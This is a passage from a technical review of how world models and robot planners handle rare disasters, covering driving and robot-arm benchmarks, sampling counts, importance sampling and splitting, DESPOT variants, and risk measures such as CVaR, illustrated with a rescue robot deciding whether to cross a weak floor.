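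Larger models did not always do better. Orbis 2, with one billion parameters, outperformed models with 16 and 22 billion. Two models placed the car ahead too far away, which made the road look safer, but Vista and two others placed it too close. A general tendency to leave too much room is therefore unlikely to explain why crashes are missing from Vista's predictions.

Liu and colleagues' results show that a planner cannot rely on samples from Orbis 2 or Cosmos3 to estimate the probability of an accident, because even in ordinary traffic the samples are spread too narrowly or centred in the wrong place. They did not test crashes, so their results do not show whether either model would predict one.

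A world model can also output a collision probability directly. *SAFER* (2026) describes a driving world model that does this and tests it on recorded collisions, 150 for each type of collision partner. Given the preceding 16 steps and the actions the driver went on to take, the model predicted 73% of collisions with vehicles 1.6 seconds before impact and 90% at 0.1 seconds, when it is too late to brake. For collisions with pedestrians, it predicted only 51% to 61%.

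*ReactBench-AD* (2026) tested whether driving models change course when something blocks the way, using camera images edited to place objects directly in the car's planned path. One of the models, Alpamayo 1.5, writes out its reasoning before it plans. Replacing this reasoning with an instruction to stop immediately raised the share of plans without a collision by 6.9 to 15.3 percentage points, but more than half of the plans still hit the object. With the newer Alpamayo 2, changing the reasoning shifted the results by at most 2.6 points. The test covers actions and does not show what the models predicted, but it suggests that even an explicit warning may have little effect on the plan.

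### Robot arms that always succeed

Recordings of robot arms have a similar bias, because engineers mostly keep the successful demonstrations. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this bias on 12 versions of robot world models. They spoiled commands that had completed a task, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object too early, and checked whether the predicted video showed a failure.

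The table shows how further training on successful demonstrations affected one family of models, DreamDojo. Both scores are out of 100, and a higher failure score means the model more often predicted failure after a spoiled command.

| Model | Completes normal tasks | Predicts failure after a spoiled command |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| Same model after further training | 92.0 | 23.1 |
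| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| Same model after further training | 92.0 | 12.8 |

The extra training made the models far better at showing normal tasks but no better at showing failures. The larger model was worse at predicting failure than the smaller one.

Yang and colleagues assumed that the spoiled commands would fail. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, ran such commands in a simulator or on a real robot arm and recorded the results. In one set of simulated tasks, 484 spoiled commands failed and 1,196 still succeeded. Some of the predictions counted as optimistic in *MiraBench* may therefore have been correct, depending on how badly its commands were spoiled.

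The bias remained when Xu and colleagues counted only confirmed failures. Even after further training on the standard data, their model predicted success for about 80% of the 484 failed commands. Adding altered commands and their real results to the training data lowered this share to 30%, with a range of 30% to 43% across four training runs. However, the model also wrongly predicted failure for more of the successful commands, with the share rising from 31% to 38%.

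The model learned most from failures that began like a success. Xu and colleagues trained it with equal numbers of either altered demonstrations or fresh failures by the robot's own control program, then measured the difference between its average scores for successful and failed commands, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was 0.124 with the altered demonstrations and 0.014 with the fresh failures. An altered demonstration matches the original up to the change, which may help the model learn what the change caused, although the two sets also differed in other ways.

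A model can miss few failures and still be poor if it predicts failure for almost every command. On another group of tasks, the model predicted success for only 2.5% of failed commands, but it also predicted failure for 99% of successful ones. Better prediction also did not reliably improve the robot's work. In one experiment, training on failed grasps made the model more sensitive to changed actions, but the robot's success at opening a drawer fell from 28 of 30 attempts to 17.

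*Is the Future Compatible?* (Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) studied *world action models*, which predict future camera images and the robot's own actions together, and compared their predictions with what happened after the robot acted. In most tasks, predictions matched reality better in successful episodes than in failed ones. On those tasks, the match alone separated successes from failures fairly well, with a score of 0.77 for one model and 0.88 for another, where guessing would score 0.5.

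In some tasks the pattern reversed. A robot that failed to turn on a tap might stall, and a motionless scene is easy to predict. Ruan and colleagues call this *background collapse*. A robot stuck in a hole could predict the wall in front of it just as accurately.

The comparison also comes too late to prevent a fall, because the robot must act first. As a substitute, Ruan and colleagues generated eight candidate actions with their predicted futures and chose the one whose future was closest to the average of all eight. Success on simulated kitchen tasks rose from 66.6% to 67.3%, about eight more successes in 1,200 attempts, which could easily be chance. On two-armed tasks it rose from 90.2% to 93.0%. The rule could do harm when disasters are rare. If all eight candidates cross the same weak floor and only one prediction shows it breaking, the robot discards that candidate for being too far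 from the average and crosses anyway.

### Rare events as the last stage

*Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (Yue, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the development of video world models into four generations. The first produces realistic short videos, the second responds to control, and the third plans complex tasks in real time. Only the fourth, which the paper presents as a goal for future models, represents low-probability events such as unexpected accidents, financial crises and volcanic eruptions.

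The order fits the evidence from driving and robot arms as a description of research priorities, but building robots in that order is risky because a third-generation robot would plan complex tasks with a model that leaves out accidents. Engineers may be able to include accidents sooner, since the Madison researchers added crashes to a 2023 video generator with about eight days of training on eight graphics processors.

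## How many futures must a robot simulate to see a rare disaster?

Suppose engineers have trained a world model that gives the weakened floor its correct 1% chance of collapsing. A planner that samples futures from this model may still never see a collapse, simply because it samples too few. If a disaster has probability *p* and the planner draws *K* independent rollouts, the chance that all of them miss it is

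(1 − p)^K

For the floor, 8 rollouts all miss the collapse 92% of the time, 64 rollouts all miss it 53% of the time, and 299 rollouts all miss it 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, a planner needs about 3/*p* rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing an event with probability *p* at least once, so it needs about 3,000 for a disaster with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

A small sample of simulated futures is enough when danger is common. Chowdhury and colleagues tested hazards that typically caused failure half the time, and found no benefit from sampling 16 or 32 futures per plan instead of eight.

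Hundreds of rollouts take a long time with current models. *DREAMSTEER* (2026), which uses a world model to choose between a robot's candidate actions, reports 0.59 seconds for a ten-step rollout on one graphics card. At that speed, 299 rollouts run one after another would take about three minutes. The driving model trained on crash footage takes 23 seconds per video, so 299 videos would take almost two hours. Parallel hardware would reduce these times, but they cover only one candidate plan.

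### Why the estimates jump around

Each simulated crossing counts as 10 minutes if the floor holds and 10,000 if it breaks. With eight rollouts, the average is 10 minutes if the floor always holds and about 1,259 if it breaks once. The true expected value is 109.9 minutes, which eight rollouts can never average.

| Rollouts | Chance that none shows a collapse | Standard deviation of the estimated cost |
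|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92% | 351 minutes |
| 64 | 53% | 124 minutes |
| 299 | 5% | 57 minutes |

The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so reducing the standard deviation to 10 minutes would take about 9,900 rollouts. *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) describes the same square-root problem for planners that search trees of simulated futures.

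The planner doesn't need an accurate estimate to choose correctly, though. The detour takes 20 minutes, and with fewer than about 1,000 rollouts, a single collapse raises the average for crossing above 20 minutes. For this floor, the chance of choosing the wrong route is therefore the chance that no rollout includes a collapse.

Comparing many plans makes the planner more likely to miss a rare disaster. Suppose it tries 100 slightly different paths across the floor and gives each its own 299 rollouts. Each path has a 5% chance of showing no collapse, so the chance that at least one looks safe is over 99%, and the planner will pick that one. Testing every plan against the same random draws, as Chowdhury and colleagues do, fixes this. All 100 paths then miss the collapse together 5% of the time, and otherwise none of them looks safe.

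### Planning over a fixed set of scenarios

*DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) builds a planner for POMDPs around such shared draws. The planner samples *K* scenarios, each consisting of a possible true state, drawn from the robot's belief, and a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 that settles every later chance event in advance. Suppose the floor breaks when the number for the crossing step is below 0.01. If a scenario's number is 0.37, the floor holds under every plan, but if it is 0.004, the floor breaks under every plan that crosses it, and a robot that takes the detour is unharmed.

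DESPOT then builds a tree that contains every sequence of actions but only the observations that occur in the sampled scenarios. With 9 actions and 16 possible observations, looking five steps ahead gives about 62 billion histories, but sampling 500 scenarios reduces this to at most 30 million. DESPOT expands only the promising parts of the tree and returns the best action it has found when time runs out.

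An older method, hindsight optimization, finds the best plan for each scenario separately and averages the results, as if the robot would know beforehand whether the floor will hold. DESPOT instead looks for one policy that does well across all the scenarios, so the policy has to hedge. It also penalizes complicated policies, because a policy with many special cases may fit only the scenarios that were sampled. This penalty reduces overfitting, but it doesn't help the robot foresee a collapse that none of the scenarios includes.

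Ye and colleagues prove that DESPOT needs only a fairly small number of scenarios if some simple policy is close to optimal, and they report good results with 500 scenarios on some very large problems. But DESPOT draws scenarios with their natural probabilities, so the chance that all K scenarios miss a disaster of probability p is still (1 − p)^K.

### Simulating the danger more often

*Importance sampling* means drawing consequential cases more often than they occur, then reweighting them so that the estimate stays correct. Let *p(s)* be the true probability of an outcome *s*, *f(s)* its cost, and *q(s)* the probability with which the planner simulates it. Multiplying and dividing by *q(s)* leaves the expected cost unchanged:

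Σ f(s) p(s) = Σ f(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × q(s)

The right-hand side is the average of *f(s)* × *p(s)*/*q(s)* when outcomes come from *q*. The planner can therefore simulate with the altered odds, multiply each cost by the weight *w(s)* = *p(s)*/*q(s)*, and average the results. This works only if *q(s)* is above zero for every outcome that contributes to the expected cost.

Suppose the planner makes the floor collapse in half its simulations. A collapse then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and a safe crossing has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If four of eight rollouts show a collapse, the estimate is

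(4 × 0.02 × 10,000 + 4 × 1.98 × 10) / 8 = 109.9 minutes,

which is exactly right. Eight rollouts now miss the collapse only 0.4% of the time, and the standard deviation of the estimate drops from 351 minutes to 32. Ordinary sampling would need nearly 1,000 rollouts to do as well.

The best possible *q* is proportional to the probability of each outcome times the size of its cost. For the floor, this *q* simulates a collapse 91% of the time. Every rollout, safe or not, then gives a weighted cost of exactly 109.9, so one rollout would be enough. But calculating this *q* requires already knowing the expected cost, so in practice engineers have to approximate *q*.

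### A tiger behind one door in a hundred

Luo, Bai and colleagues added this reweighting to DESPOT in *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (2016) and called the result IS-DESPOT. They knew of no earlier use of importance sampling in robot planning under uncertainty.

The simplest test, AsymmetricTiger, changes the classic tiger puzzle so that the tiger is behind the right door only once in 100 games, but opening that door when the tiger is there carries a penalty of 10,000. The other rewards and the accuracy of listening stay the same.

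In this problem the reward from a given starting state is itself random, because it depends on what the agent hears. Luo and colleagues prove that the best sampling probability for a state is then proportional to

p(s) × √(mean² + variance)

where the mean and variance are those of the total reward from that state. In a longer version of the paper, Luo, Bai and colleagues give the figures they estimated from simulations:

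| Tiger's position | True probability | Mean reward | Variance | Sampling probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.99 | 4.36 | 7.34 | 0.40 | 2.475 |
| Right | 0.01 | −65.84 | 566,978.9 | 0.60 | 0.0167 |

The formula gives 0.99 × √(4.36² + 7.34) = 5.08 for the left door and 0.01 × √(65.84² + 566,978.9) = 7.56 for the right. The right door's sampling probability is therefore 7.56 / (5.08 + 7.56) = 0.60, and the left door's is 0.40. The right door's weight is 0.01/0.60 = 0.0167, and the left door's is 0.99/0.40 = 2.475.

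Most of the emphasis on the right door comes from the variance. The agent loses 10,000 when it opens the door onto the tiger, but the mean is only −65.84 because the agent usually listens first and rarely opens that door. A formula that used just the mean would sample the dangerous state only 13% of the time.

IS-DESPOT played almost optimally with 32 scenarios, while plain DESPOT did not reach that level even with 500. At odds of 1 in 100, 500 draws nearly always include the dangerous state, but after the agent hears one sound from the left, the chance that the tiger is on the right falls to about 0.18%. Opening the right door still has an expected reward of about −7.8, so the agent should listen again. However, 500 new scenarios drawn at 0.18% leave out the dangerous state 41% of the time, and a planner whose scenarios omit it will calculate a certain gain of 10 and open the door. After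 the same sound, the importance formula would put the tiger on the right in about 21% of scenarios, so even 32 scenarios would almost always include that state.

### Results on larger problems

Luo and colleagues gave each planner one second per step. The table shows average total rewards with 95% confidence intervals. The normalized version of IS-DESPOT divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of samples, which adds a small bias but often makes the estimates steadier.

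| Task | DESPOT | IS-DESPOT | IS-DESPOT, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| AsymmetricTiger | −2.20 ± 1.78 | 3.70 ± 0.49 | 3.75 ± 0.47 |
| CollisionAvoidance | −1.05 ± 0.27 | −0.87 ± 0.19 | −0.44 ± 0.12 |
| Demining | −11.09 ± 2.45 | −3.45 ± 1.76 | −3.69 ± 1.80 |
| RockSample | 18.37 ± 0.28 | 18.30 ± 0.32 | 18.68 ± 0.28 |
| Pocman | 317.90 ± 4.17 | 315.13 ± 4.92 | 326.92 ± 3.89 |

In CollisionAvoidance, an aircraft crosses a grid and loses 1,000 points if it hits a randomly moving obstacle, whose position it can observe only roughly. Only the normalized version of IS-DESPOT clearly beat DESPOT on this task. In Demining, a robot searches a field of 100 cells, each with a 5% chance of holding a mine, using a sensor that is 90% accurate. It gains 10 points for each correct report, loses 10 for each false one, and loses 1,000 if it steps on a mine. IS-DESPOT scored better than DESPOT because it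 set off fewer mines. The task is based on a 2015 demining contest that a team using plain DESPOT had won.

Importance sampling brought no clear gain in RockSample, a problem in which a robot looks for valuable rocks and there are no rare critical states. It wouldn't help with the original tiger puzzle either. The puzzle's two states are equally likely and equally dangerous, so it's best to sample them at their natural probabilities.

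Luo and colleagues also tested the method on a small self-driving vehicle among pedestrians. They staged a scene in which a pedestrian walked towards a shop and then turned abruptly towards a garage. Plain DESPOT had almost no samples of the turn, so the vehicle accelerated and later had to make an emergency stop. With IS-DESPOT, the vehicle held its speed, then slowed down in time. One staged scene is weak evidence, but in 15,000 simulated drives with each planner, IS-DESPOT's collision rate was just over a quarter of DESPOT's, with similar travel times.

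Raising the penalty for a collision, an obvious alternative, barely reduced the collision rate in the simulated drives. If no sampled future contains a collision, the planner multiplies the penalty by zero, however large it is.

Importance sampling can become unreliable on long plans because the weights multiply at every step. Suppose a robot has to cross ten weak floors, each with a 1% chance of breaking, and the planner simulates each one breaking half the time. All ten floors hold in only one of every 1,024 simulations on average, and that rollout has a weight of 1.98^10, or about 926. The real chance of ten safe crossings is 90%, so the estimate depends on whether the simulations include one of these rollouts. In Luo and colleagues' guarantee, the possible error grows in proportion to the largest weight and the largest reward, so engineers must keep the distortion at each step small.

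### Tree search with rare large losses

Many planners use Monte Carlo tree search, which does not fix its scenarios in advance. The program simulates one future at a time from the current state, follows promising actions down a growing tree, finishes the simulation with a simple default policy, and updates the average reward of every action on the path. To decide which action to try next, a common version picks the one with the highest value of

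average reward + c √(ln n / nᵢ)

where *n* is the total number of tries so far, *nᵢ* is the number of tries of that action, and *c* is the exploration constant. The second term favours actions that the program has tried less often.

*Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events* (Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer, 2017) shows that no single value of *c* works well when disasters are possible in some places and not in others. The paper uses a game with two choices, one with a penalty of about 30 per play and the other about 70. A harder version adds a 10% chance of a 1,000-point penalty to each choice. With *c* set to 50, the program did well in the easy version, but in the hard one it picked the better choice only 60% of the time, close to guessing. A few early disasters, or a lucky run without any, can fix the program's ranking of the two choices before its estimates of their average penalties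 are reliable.

A constant of 400 worked in the hard version but made the program waste tries in the easy one. After 1,000 plays, the exploration term for an action falls below the 40-point difference between the choices once the program has tried that action about 11 times with *c* = 50, or about 690 times with *c* = 400. In a real search tree, some branches pass close to danger and others don't, so no single constant will suit them all.

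Kim and colleagues propose two ways around this. The first keeps both constants and treats the choice between them as another game. At each decision point in the tree, the program separately records how well it does with each constant and increasingly uses the better one.

The second method drops the constant and models the rewards as a mixture of two groups, ordinary results and disasters. For each action, the program estimates the average reward in each group and the chance of a disaster. It then draws a random value for each of these three quantities, based on the results so far, combines them into an expected reward, and picks the action with the highest one. The program learns faster because a disaster no longer distorts its estimate of the average ordinary reward. Across many settings of the two-choice game, the adaptive constants beat the standard methods in 73% of cases, and the mixture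 model beat them in 78%.

They also simulated a rover that had to cross a small minefield, where each explosion cost 10,000. Both new methods came closer to the best possible result than the standard ones, especially with little computing time. With plenty of time, all the methods except the one with the small constant ended up about equal. (The rover could drive on after an explosion, so the disasters in this test were expensive but not irreversible.)

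In a harder problem, one of five unmanned aircraft lost its GPS signal and had to choose a new route without coming too close to the others. It received a reward of 100 for each waypoint and a penalty of 10,000 for a near-collision. Compared with the mean of the six methods tested, the average return was 28% higher with the mixture model, 24% higher with the adaptive constants, and 72% lower with the small constant alone. Kim and colleagues do not report how many near-collisions each method prevented.

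*Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tree search that stores a distribution of results for each action instead of only the average. This lets the planner optimize conditional value at risk, and the paper reports fewer catastrophic outcomes. *Variance Driven Exploration* (2026), another tree search, uses the variance in the results to direct its simulations. It found the best policies in three small grid worlds, including a frozen lake with holes. But an action whose first few simulations all went well shows little variance, so this method can also miss a rare disaster.

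### Copying the futures that come close

Kim and colleagues also tried *splitting*, which breaks a rare event into less rare stages. Suppose the rescue floor cracks in one crossing in ten, and a cracked floor collapses one time in ten. In 100 simulated crossings, the floor cracks in about 10. The planner makes 10 copies of each of these and continues them independently, so about 10 of the 100 copies end in a collapse. Each copy counts as a tenth of a crossing, which gives the correct overall rate of 1 in 100. Ordinary sampling would have produced about one collapse from 100 crossings.

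For the aircraft, the stages were distances of 500 and 200 feet from another aircraft, with two copies at each stage. Kim and colleagues tried splitting with five methods. It raised the returns of all five by 2% to 16% and changed computing time by no more than 10%.

Unlike importance sampling, splitting doesn't change the simulator's probabilities, so it suits a learned model whose probabilities are hard to edit. But it needs some sign of approaching danger. If the boards snap without cracking first, there is no intermediate stage to copy from. The results also depend on the choice of stages and the number of copies, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) makes the same point about splitting methods in general.

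### Someone has to know where to look

All these methods sample dangerous events more often, so the dangers must either be specified in advance or have already occurred in simulation. Kim and colleagues gave the mixture model the size of the disaster in advance. Luo and colleagues studied past near-collisions to choose which events to boost for their self-driving vehicle. They found three causes: pedestrians who changed direction, brakes that failed several steps in a row, and people who walked straight into the vehicle, perhaps while looking at a phone. This approach would miss any cause that had not yet produced a near-collision.

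Luo and colleagues learned the sampling odds for each of the five simulated tasks from 50,000 runs with plain DESPOT. That works for a tiger that is behind the right door once in 100 games. If the dangerous state came up once in a million runs, the 50,000 runs would have a 95% chance of missing it entirely, and the program would then learn nothing about it. Luo and colleagues also had to choose by hand which features of a situation the program would use, such as the distance to the nearest mine.

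A rough idea of the danger may not be enough either. In Pocman, a version of Pac-Man in which the player often can't see the ghosts, Luo and colleagues first made the ghosts chase the player more often at every distance. The score was 317, the same as without importance sampling. With the learned odds, which raised the chance of a chase by different amounts at different distances, the score was 327.

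Engineers can protect against a bad guess by reserving some of the rollouts for the model's natural odds. If a tenth of the rollouts follow those odds, no weight can exceed 10. But only that tenth can be relied on to reveal a danger nobody anticipated, so seeing a 1% event of that kind takes about 3,000 rollouts instead of 299. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar safeguard when choosing training scenarios for robots.

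The probability *p* also depends on who is choosing the actions. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) used random play-throughs to check game rules that a language model had written as code. One rule decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. By the (1 − p)^K formula, a check of 50 random games has a 28% chance of never triggering that rule. A program that planned without the rule scored 40.4% against an opponent that planned with it, compared with 49.5% in an even match. Similarly, a planner that looks for shortcuts may send a robot onto weak floors far more often than the operators who recorded its training data did.

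In another of Aguilar Martín's games, about 2,000 random play-throughs failed to expose a faulty piece of code. Replacing one of them with a game played by a competent planner exposed it. For robots, this suggests looking for disasters along the paths the planner tends to choose.

### Importance sampling and splitting in learned models

Researchers have recently applied both methods to generative models, mostly language models. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) altered a language model's weights so that it produced a chosen rare output more often, then corrected for the change by importance sampling. In their most verifiable tests, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events with a probability below 1 in 10 million. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026)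 uses a method close to splitting. It leaves the model unchanged and shifts the sampling effort towards unfinished texts that seem likely to lead to the event.

*AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines splitting with a learned predictive model. A conventional climate simulator produces the futures, and a fast learned model picks which ones to copy by forecasting which are heading for the extreme event. Errors in the learned model can waste computation, but the conventional simulator still determines what happens in each future. A rescue robot could do the same if it had a trustworthy physical simulation of the building, but it usually won't.

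Work on robots has not yet gone as far. The model by He and colleagues predicts the risk of failure, but they use it to choose training scenarios and to switch between two control policies, not to sample futures for a planner. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), by Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, uses importance sampling to estimate how often autonomous systems fail. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) steers a generative model towards failures. Both methods are meant for testing. According to *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), methods that use a world model to correct a robot's actions during operation still rely mostly on the model's ordinary predictions.

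Seo and colleagues' StressDream, which steers a video model towards a described accident, is the closest to a planning tool. But it doesn't estimate how likely the bad future is, so a planner can't tell a 1-in-100 chance of collapse from an even chance. A planner that judged each route by its worst plausible video would avoid every floor that could break. Seo and colleagues also report that current video models take several minutes to generate each future. When they steered a version of the driving model Vista trained without collision data, it could not produce a collision.

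Even a model that can simulate the disaster may assign it the wrong probability, and reweighting doesn't correct that error. If the model assigns a 0.1% probability to the rescue floor collapsing instead of 1%, even perfect importance sampling will give an expected loss of 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 10,000 = 19.99 minutes, and the robot will cross because the detour takes 20.

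## How should an unlikely disaster be weighed against the likely outcome?

A planner that has simulated the collapse and correctly estimated its probability at 1% still needs a rule for comparing a route that usually takes 10 minutes with one that always takes 20. Roboticists mainly use four rules, which can lead the same robot to take different routes.

### Four rules for one floor

Let *C(s)* be the cost of a route in minutes if outcome *s* occurs, counting the loss of the robot as 10,000, and let *p(s)* be the probability of that outcome. The rescue robot has so far minimized the *expected cost*,

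E[C] = Σ p(s) C(s)

which is 109.9 for crossing and 20 for the detour.

A *chance constraint* puts a cap, δ, on the probability of failure. The planner discards every route that breaks the condition

P(failure) ≤ δ

and then typically takes the quickest route that remains. With a cap of 0.5% the robot takes the detour. With a cap of 2% it crosses, and it would still cross if the team valued the robot at a million minutes, because the cap takes no account of how bad a failure is.

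*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

CVaR_α(C) = min over w of { w + E[max(C − w, 0)] / α }

The best *w* is the shortest time in the worst fraction of outcomes. If α is 5%, that fraction consists of the 1% of crossings that end in a collapse and another 4% that take the usual 10 minutes. The CVaR of crossing is therefore (0.01 × 10,000 + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = 2,008 minutes. The detour always takes 20 minutes, so its CVaR is 20 minutes.

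The *worst-case* rule compares only the highest cost each route could have, max C(s), which is 10,000 for crossing.

The table applies the rules to three versions of the floor, with a cap of 2% and CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes. The detour adds 20 minutes in all three.

| Rule | 1% chance of losing 10,000 minutes | 1% chance of losing 500 minutes | 0.01% chance of losing 500 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
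| Expected cost | 109.9, detour | 14.9, cross | 10.05, cross |
| Chance constraint | within cap, cross | within cap, cross | within cap, cross |
| CVaR | 2,008, detour | 108, detour | 11, cross |
| Worst case | 10,000, detour | 500, detour | 500, detour |

In the middle column, expected cost and CVaR rank the two routes differently. Over 1,000 trips, a team that always crosses spends about 14,900 minutes, counting each of the ten lost robots as 500 minutes, while a team that always takes the detour spends 20,000. Crossing makes sense for a team with many cheap robots, but a team with only one could lose it early and be unable to make the remaining trips.

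Using CVaR over the worst 5% here has the same effect as multiplying the chance of collapse by 20. If the floor broke 20% of the time, the expected loss from crossing would be 0.2 × 500 + 0.8 × 10 = 108 minutes, the same figure as in the table. This gives some protection against a model that underestimates danger. Suppose the model estimates the chance of losing 10,000 minutes at 0.1% instead of 1%. A planner that minimizes expected loss would then cross, but one that minimizes CVaR would still take the detour, because the CVaR of crossing is about 210 minutes.

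But no risk measure can account for a collapse that the model never generated, and multiplying its weight by 20 still gives zero. Eight ordinary rollouts usually contain no collapse, so the planner calculates an average, a CVaR and a worst case of 10 minutes each, and a failure rate of zero. Eight rollouts are also too few to estimate this CVaR when one does contain a collapse. The worst 5% of eight is less than half a rollout, so a planner that rounds up uses only the single worst one and gets either 10 or 10,000 minutes, never 2,008. If the planner instead simulates the collapse in half of its rollouts and reweights them, four collapses out of eight give exactly 2,008.

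### Which rules are rational for a robot?

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, tried to settle the choice by listing conditions that any sensible rule should meet. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and makes each owner deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot may cause. The size of the deposit is the robot's risk. They propose six conditions:

- Monotonicity: if one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit must be at least as large.
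- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost of 5 adds 5 to the deposit.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- Subadditivity: the deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits.
- Comonotone additivity: if the two robots' costs always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals that sum.
- Law invariance: two tasks with the same probabilities of the same costs need the same deposit.

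Expected cost, CVaR and the worst case all meet the conditions, so the conditions give no basis for choosing among them. They do rule out some popular alternatives, such as adding the variance of the cost to its mean. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller that costs 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on which of four equally likely disturbances occurs, with one that costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first never costs more than the second, but its mean plus variance is 3.75 against 3.44, so a robot minimizing that sum would choose the second.

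*Value at risk*, the smallest cost that a route exceeds with a probability of at most α, is not subadditive, meaning that the combined risk of two routes can be greater than the sum of their separate risks. Suppose two robots cross separate floors, each with an independent 4% chance of collapse. A crossing counts as 10 minutes if the floor holds and 500 if it collapses. At α = 5%, each crossing has a value at risk of 10 minutes, but the pair has a value at risk of 510 minutes because the chance that at least one floor collapses is 7.8%. Chance constraints share this weakness, since capping the probability of exceeding some cost limits value at risk. Majumdar and Pavone accept them for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not where failures differ in severity.

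They also cite a theorem that every rule meeting all six conditions is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. To set the weight on each part of the tail, they suggest learning from how people judge risk in the same kind of work. They are less sure about the two conditions on combining risks. A humanoid robot that must keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target cannot do one task without the other, so it is unclear what a separate deposit for each task would mean.

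A different objection comes from classical decision theory. *Reference-Dependent Utility Optimization for Goal-Oriented Communication Systems* (2026) notes that the theory's axioms govern how someone ranks gambles, whereas the axioms for risk measures govern how a score for losses behaves. If 500 minutes captures everything the team would lose with the robot, following CVaR wastes an average of 5.1 minutes per trip. If the team still dislikes the gamble, perhaps because it has no second robot, it can raise the 500-minute figure until the expected-cost rule also picks the detour. Majumdar and Pavone argue that reshaping costs until the robot behaves well can become "cost function hacking" and cause irrational behaviour elsewhere. For the rescue floor, though, both methods require someone to justify a number, which is the robot's value for the expected-cost rule and the size of the tail for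 CVaR.

*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) shows that a tiny change in the probabilities can move CVaR by any amount. Suppose a faulty world model adds a 0.1% chance of a nonsensical future in which the robot loses ten million minutes. The expected loss from crossing rises by about 10,000 minutes and the CVaR over the worst 5% by about 200,000, while the value at risk stays at 10. Shapiro and Li note that some researchers consider this sensitivity an advantage. It is an advantage for the rescue floor, because the chance of a real collapse also leaves value at risk unchanged. But it means that a planner using CVaR needs a model that rarely predicts false disasters.

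CVaR can also make a robot abandon its plan when nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose the robot must first pass under a ceiling with a 5% chance of falling, which would lose it 10,000 minutes, and then choose between the detour and a floor with a 1% chance of losing it 500. At the start, the falling ceiling accounts for all of the worst 5% of outcomes, so both plans have a CVaR of 10,000. If the planner breaks the tie by expected loss, it plans to cross the floor. Once the robot is safely past the ceiling, crossing has a CVaR of 108, so the robot switches to the detour. The survey *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) concludes that one-off risk measures are inadequate for systems whose risks vary over time. Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying the measure step by step, from the last decision back to the first, which removes the inconsistency. They concede that the resulting number is harder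 to interpret than the CVaR of the whole mission.

### Moving obstacles

A robot can fail before it hits anything. For example, if it enters a clear, narrow passage and a cart then blocks the far end, it may have no good move left. In *RCSP*, Han and Zhu (2026) built a planner for this situation.

The planner keeps a small set of guesses about how each nearby obstacle moves: standing still, moving slowly, steadily or fast, giving way, or pushing ahead. After every observation it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted it best, but never drops any guess to zero. It then samples short futures from the weighted mixture and tries each candidate velocity in all of them. The score of a velocity is

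average progress towards the goal − λ × CVaR_α of the risk

where the risk in each future is highest when the robot comes closest to an obstacle, and λ sets the price of risk. Finally, a safety filter checks the chosen velocity against the obstacles currently in view and replaces it if the gap would become too small.

In 60 simulated runs through closing bottlenecks, the full planner, which used both CVaR and the filter, always reached the goal without a collision, while a conventional local planner collided every time. When Han and Zhu replaced CVaR with the average risk and kept the filter, the robot collided once in 60 runs. When they kept CVaR and removed the filter, it collided in 28 runs and reached the goal in only 11. In these tests, the filter prevented most of the collisions, and using CVaR instead of the average made a difference of only one collision.

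The full RCSP planner needed 536 milliseconds per decision, compared with 21 for the conventional one. On DynaBARN, a public benchmark with moving obstacles, it succeeded in 80% of 30 simulated worlds, while two mature planners, DWA and TEB, succeeded in 97% and 93%. The benchmark's success rate is an incomplete measure, because RCSP always stopped within 45 centimetres of the goal and the other two did so in less than a third of the worlds. Han and Zhu present RCSP as an addition to existing navigation software and have not tested it on a physical robot.

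They also prove how far an estimated CVaR can be from the model's true value. With *N* futures, *m* candidate commands and a largest possible risk of *B*, the error for every command is, with probability 1 − η, at most

(B/α) √(ln(2m/η) / 2N)

Suppose there are two routes and the largest possible loss is 10,000 minutes. Guaranteeing an estimate of the average loss to within 1,000 minutes, with 95% confidence, takes about 220 rollouts. The same guarantee for the CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes takes about 88,000, because the number grows with 1/α², where α is the fraction of outcomes in the tail. This bound is conservative, but a smaller tail does require more rollouts because fewer of them fall in it. The guarantee also applies only to the futures the model generates, which may not match the real ones.

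### Danger hidden in the belief

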